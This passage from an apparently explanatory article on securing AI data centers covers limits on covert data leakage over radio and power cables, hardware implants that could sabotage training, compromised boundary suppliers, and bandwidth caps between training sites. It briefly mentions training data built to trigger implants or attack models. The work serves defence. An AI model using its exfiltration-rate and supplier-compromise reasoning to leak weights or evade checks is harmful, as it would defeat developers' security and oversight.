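An upper limit on leakage is harder to establish than a leak. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate that a noisy channel can carry without errors:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the signal strength divided by the noise strength. To limit a 1-gigahertz band to 1 kilobit per second, the defender must keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. The draft's shielded racks could do this in theory. But AI racks need large openings for cables and cooling, and MIRI doubts that enclosures around them could easily meet the same specification. It proposes cheaper enclosures with a jammer inside to raise the noise.

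Power cables are worse because a filter has to let the electricity through. According to MIRI, even filters built to government anti-eavesdropping specifications commonly leave a band of several kilohertz open. With 10 kilohertz open and a signal as strong as the noise, each cable can carry 10 kilobits per second. A signal 100 times stronger than the noise raises that to about 67 kilobits per second. A group of eight racks may have 64 power cables, which together could carry 640 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second. At those rates, leaking a terabyte would take about three weeks to five months.

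These are theoretical maximums, and real devices would do worse. MIRI suggests adding noise to each cable and having the defender's own sensor subtract it, which might cut the rate to tens of bits per second. Until someone builds and measures that equipment, a developer can honestly claim a limit of 10 kilobits per second only for its network, not in total.

### Sabotage needs no way out

A cluster could pass every test above while its accelerators return wrong numbers. Isolation helps a little, because an outsider can no longer send the implant a command by radio or over the network. But training data still comes in from outside, and a rare pattern in it could trigger the implant. The draft requires developers to screen incoming data for content meant to attack the models, but it also states that current methods don't work well against skilled attackers. Those methods also wouldn't check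 for a signal to a chip.

Ordinary faults can hide tampering. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware failures occur daily, sometimes hourly, in the largest AI data centers. Some defective chips also pass factory tests and then make arithmetic errors without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption.

The best available test is to repeat some of the work on other machines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on monitoring AI agreements, relies on this kind of recomputation and cross-checking so that nobody has to trust a single digital device. A developer could repeat a random 1 percent of its training steps on accelerators from a different company. If an implant had corrupted 100 steps, the developer would have a 63 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. With 300 corrupted steps, the chance would be 95 percent.

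Comparing results is hard because accelerators from different companies round numbers slightly differently. The developer has to tolerate small differences, and a careful attacker would keep the errors within that tolerance. Using identical accelerators would remove most of the rounding problem, but a Trojan in the masks used to make the chips could cause the same error in both. A mismatch could come from sabotage or a bad chip, but repeated faults in accelerators from one shipment would be a good reason to open those machines.

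### The barriers have suppliers too

Encryptors, rate limiters, data diodes, filters and sensors come from factories, and a state that knows a developer relies on them will try to alter them. A compromised rate limiter could let more data through when the implant signals it to.

The draft's pair of encryptors is a reasonable defense. If a state has a 5 percent chance of compromising each one, and the two are independent, it has a 0.25 percent chance of compromising both. But the draft treats suppliers as different if different companies produce the encryptors, and two companies may buy the same chip from the same factory. A tester should ask for the parts lists of both devices. The two-supplier rule also covers only encryptors, although the limiter protects the weights more directly. Adding a second limiter in series, from a different maker, would be cheap.

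Boundary devices are easier to test than servers. A cluster might have 10,000 servers but only a few dozen boundary devices, so a laboratory could examine a large share of the devices, and the developer could buy spares anonymously from ordinary stock for comparison. The devices are also much simpler than an accelerator. RAND's preference for minimal, formally verified parts makes most sense at this boundary.

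### Training across several sites

Large developers increasingly train one model in several places. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centers over dedicated fiber so that they can work on the same model almost in real time. The draft doesn't allow such a link between weight enclaves, because an attacker could use any link fast enough to synchronize training to steal the weights.

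Two sites that exchange a terabyte of updates every ten seconds need 800 gigabits per second, which is 800,000 times a cap of 1 megabit per second. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had earlier proposed limiting bandwidth deliberately to hinder distributed training. For example, a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside could still answer text questions, but it couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run elsewhere.

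One of the main open questions Thiergart and colleagues list is whether even several good encryptors in series can protect a long-distance link against a state. If not, developers would have to carry training updates between sites on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day, which the draft describes as speculative. A developer that trains in one building avoids the question but needs all its power and chips there. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a research training program, the task force is now prototyping mock SL5 data centers. A prototype could show how much working this way slows a developer, which companies will want to know before they agree to a cap.
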